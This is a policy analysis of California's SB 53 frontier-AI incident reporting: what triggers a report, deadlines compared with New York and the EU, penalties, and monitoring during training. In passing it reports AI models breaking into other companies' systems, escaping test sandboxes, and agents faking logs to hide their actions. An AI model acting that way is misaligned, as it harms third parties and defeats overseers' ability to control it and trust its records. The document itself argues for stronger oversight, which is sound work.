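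California could avoid part of this problem by basing the reporting duty on a specific event instead of a level of risk. For example, the act could require a report whenever a frontier model gets into somebody else's computer system without authorization. That would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the three cases that Anthropic found in its test logs, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. This rule would not cover a model that broke out of its sandbox but stayed inside its developer's own network, so lawmakers might want to add escapes from any environment meant to be isolated.

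This kind of trigger would be better than either the July list or the current one. Minor deceptions could go into the quarterly summary as totals, with a few examples.

The remaining objection to a wider trigger is that it could discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search its logs, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. The best answer is to require companies to monitor their models as well as report what they find.

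### Fifteen days or 72 hours

New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act when the California committee wrote its July analysis. The committee noted that the act would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, while SB 53 would allow 15 days. It asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to deal with an imminent threat.

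The committee responded by adding the 24-hour disclosure to law enforcement and leaving the general deadline alone. That disclosure is also the best defense of the 15-day deadline, because if the police or the fire department already know about an emergency, Cal OES can wait for a more considered account of what happened.

But the 24-hour rule covers only risks of death or serious physical injury. Suppose a frontier model is breaking into one bank after another and has already destroyed more than $1 billion worth of data. That is a critical safety incident, but the developer has 15 days to tell the state because nobody's life is in danger. Banks that the model hasn't reached yet would benefit from a much earlier warning.

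The July version of the emergency rule was stricter, requiring disclosure "as soon as practicable" and within 24 hours at most. Lawmakers later removed "as soon as practicable", so a developer that could phone the fire department within ten minutes can now take the full 24 hours and still meet SB 53's deadline.

#### Reports that are early and wrong

Business groups argued in both July and September that even 15 days could be too short, because "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery," and asked for more flexibility while a company investigates. A 72-hour deadline would make this problem worse. A company reporting that early might blame the wrong model or report an engineer's mistake as an escape.

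The Hugging Face breach shows that the business groups were right about how long an investigation takes. OpenAI published its own report on August 26, 36 days after announcing that its models were responsible. The public learned about the agents' faked logs at about the same time. A report due within 72 hours or fifteen days probably would not have contained those facts.

But that weakens the case for a 15-day deadline. If a full account takes five weeks, waiting 15 days gives the state neither an early warning nor a complete explanation. It would make more sense to require a few sentences within 72 hours and a fuller report after a month or two. SB 53 already allows a developer to amend its report, so the main change would be to make the second report compulsory.

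The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. It gives developers two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Developers then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report afterward. Giving a breach a shorter deadline than a death is sensible if fast reporting is meant to let other people protect themselves.

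#### When the clock starts

Besides setting a deadline of a different length, New York's law uses a "reasonable belief" standard, while California's period starts when a developer discovers an incident.

Suppose a company reasonably believes on December 1 that a model has caused an incident, and confirms it on December 15. Under a 72-hour rule based on reasonable belief, its report is due on December 4. If "discovering" an incident in California means confirming it, the state's 15-day deadline falls on December 30. Of the 26-day gap, 12 days come from the longer deadline and 14 from the later start. Shortening California's deadline to 72 hours without defining "discovering" would remove less than half of that gap.

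A developer covered by both states' laws would have to report to New York within 72 hours anyway, so a matching deadline in California would add little work.

#### Penalties for late reports

A shorter deadline would lead to more honest mistakes. The July amendments would have given a developer 30 days to fix an unknowing, low-risk violation, such as a late document, before it faced a penalty of at most $10,000. The enacted law has no such grace period and a single maximum of $1 million, although the amount depends on severity. The business groups called that excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

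A sixty-day grace period is too long for an incident report, because a company could ignore a 72-hour deadline for two months without paying a penalty. But it would be reasonable to bring back the low penalty for a report that is a day or two late because of an honest mistake.

The emergency shutdown power that the state recommended in November strengthens the case for faster reporting, because the power would be much less useful if developers could lawfully wait until day 15 to tell officials about the danger.

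A short notice within 72 hours seems better than the current rule, but only if lawmakers also make the trigger easier to apply. A company can tell within three days that its model has entered another firm's network, but it often needs longer to judge whether a false log entry demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A three-day deadline for that judgment would mostly produce guesses.

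### Serious events in training and testing

SB 53's incident duties can already apply to an unreleased model, but an accident in training or testing usually falls outside them because it doesn't injure anyone. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. The expert group anticipated this problem in 2025, when it wrote that oversight was critical for "internal testing and safety controls" as well as for what models do in public.

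OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, now wants the law to cover this stage more fully. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an August 21 LinkedIn post by the company's global affairs team. In it, OpenAI asked that the law require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation to detect potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

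This proposal concerns finding incidents, not reporting them. If California adopted it without also changing the definition of a critical safety incident, companies would find more escapes but still wouldn't have to tell the state about most of them.

#### Planned and unplanned results

The best argument against requiring companies to report what happens in tests is that tests are designed to make models misbehave. A company that had to report every bad result might run easier tests, or fewer of them. Both the company and the state would then know less about its models.

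Lawmakers could answer this objection by distinguishing the result of a test from its effects on the outside world. A developer would not have to report the results of a hacking test, but would have to report that the model attacked a real company during the test. The current exception for evaluations covers only deception and doesn't make this distinction.

#### Reaching a danger threshold

The July amendments would have required reports much earlier. A developer would have had to report the first time a model reached a threshold the developer had set for a dangerous capability or a catastrophic risk, even if no accident had occurred.

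In the earlier example of an in-house model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks, the company finishes its assessment on July 5 and the state receives a summary on September 30. Under the July trigger, the report would have been due by July 20, 72 days sooner.

Even with that trigger, some reports would not have been due until after the model's release. OpenAI had concluded by September 1 that its Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and it released the model on September 3. If OpenAI reached that conclusion on September 1, a fifteen-day report wouldn't have been due until September 16. To be sure of learning about such a conclusion before release, the state would have to require developers to report it before they deploy the model.

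There are two good objections to this trigger. First, each company sets its own thresholds, so a cautious company with low thresholds would report more often than a careless one, and every company would have a reason to raise its thresholds. Second, reaching a threshold is often an expected result of research, so counting it as a critical safety incident would make the state's annual incident figures harder to interpret. A separate notice of dangerous capabilities would solve the second problem but not the first.

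#### The cost to smaller companies

Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and meaningful amounts of computing power, and had delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubted that competitors could absorb such costs as easily as a large company. One expert in the article thought the rules might help OpenAI keep its lead. The company also had an obvious interest in looking responsible a month after the breach.

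OpenAI's motives don't settle whether the proposal is good, but the cost matters. Before SB 53 passed, the business groups made almost the opposite complaint about small companies, arguing that the bill focused too much on developer size and left out small firms, which "can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models". If they were right, exempting small companies would leave some dangerous models unmonitored.

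Reporting costs far less than monitoring, since a report can be a few sentences long. California already requires incident reports from frontier developers of every size, so it could widen that duty for all of them and require continuous monitoring only from those with more than $500 million in revenue. It could at least require a small developer running the same kind of hacking test to disconnect the test from the internet, which is cheaper than monitoring every action.

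Business groups also called it infeasible to report incidents that happen after somebody else modifies a company's model or builds a product on it. The company, large or small, often can't see what happens at that point. This is a serious objection to a broad duty to monitor released models. It is much weaker for training and testing, where the developer usually controls the computers and keeps the logs.

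### Summary or full assessment

The July version of SB 53 would have made large developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They could have redacted trade secrets and anything that threatened cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The committee reasoned that the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release, and that publication would help the public and outside experts prepare for them.

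Under the enacted law, only Cal OES receives anything. It receives a summary, which it has to take at face value, as Kwon and Casper argue.

The best argument for keeping the filings short is security. A full assessment might describe exactly which kinds of sabotage a company's monitoring fails to catch. If every large developer sent such a document to the same state office every three months, that office would be an attractive target for spies. The business groups made this argument even about the summaries, warning that without "ironclad safeguards" the filings could make people less safe, because criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them.

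SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's records, so the state could have seen the details when it needed them without collecting everything in advance. California could add a similar right to SB 53, and could let officials read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices instead of taking copies. This would be better than requiring full assessments every quarter, because officials could check any summary they doubted, and anyone who broke into the state's files would find only summaries.

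A right of access would work only if it came with a new rule requiring developers to keep their internal-use assessments. The July version of the bill would have required developers who published a redacted assessment to keep the unredacted text for five years. That requirement stopped applying to these assessments when lawmakers replaced publication with a confidential summary.

#### Fixed or self-chosen schedule

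Under the bill's July version, each company would have chosen its own reporting schedule and stated it, in days, in its published safety protocol. The enacted law sets a default of three months but lets a company switch to another reasonable schedule by writing privately to Cal OES, so the public cannot see which schedule the company chose.

The business groups called quarterly reporting unnecessary. They had a point, since a company whose models and safeguards haven't changed has little new to tell the state. A schedule that follows changes to the models can produce fewer, more useful filings. But a company might choose a schedule that suits its publicity plans, or decide that no change is big enough to report.

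A fixed date makes a missing report easy to notice and lets officials compare companies over the same period. The best arrangement is probably to keep the quarterly filing as a minimum, allow a very short one when nothing has changed, and adopt Delaney and colleagues' recommendation of an update within 14 days of a major change. If companies can still choose their own schedules, they should have to publish them, as the July version required.

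### What California may change in 2027

California's Government Operations Agency produced the November 18 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES. Newsom had ordered the work in September. According to Kuang, his directive revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The Governor's summary of the report proposes to "expand safety incident reporting" and to require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. It doesn't specify which new events companies would have to report, or propose a new deadline. The summary presents the recommendations as a response to models escaping from tests, so an expansion that kept the current harm requirements would miss many of the events that prompted the recommendations.

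The report also recommends independent safety testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. This could matter as much as a new reporting rule, because outside testers present during training may notice incidents that the developer missed or would prefer not to report. The benefit to the state would depend on whether testers could tell officials what they saw. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover them, although the July version of the bill would have protected outside organizations that assess catastrophic risk, along with their employees.

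Governor-elect Becerra has promised quick legislation and regards the expert panel's work as a starting point. According to Newsroom America, he doesn't think AI companies should "grade their own safety" and wants them to earn the public's trust through verification. His published remarks don't commit him to a wider definition of an incident or a 72-hour deadline.

Some supporters don't want to wait for him. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also called for immediate action.

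Changing the three timed duties would require new legislation, because the statute sets their triggers and deadlines. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but requires a two-thirds vote in each house.
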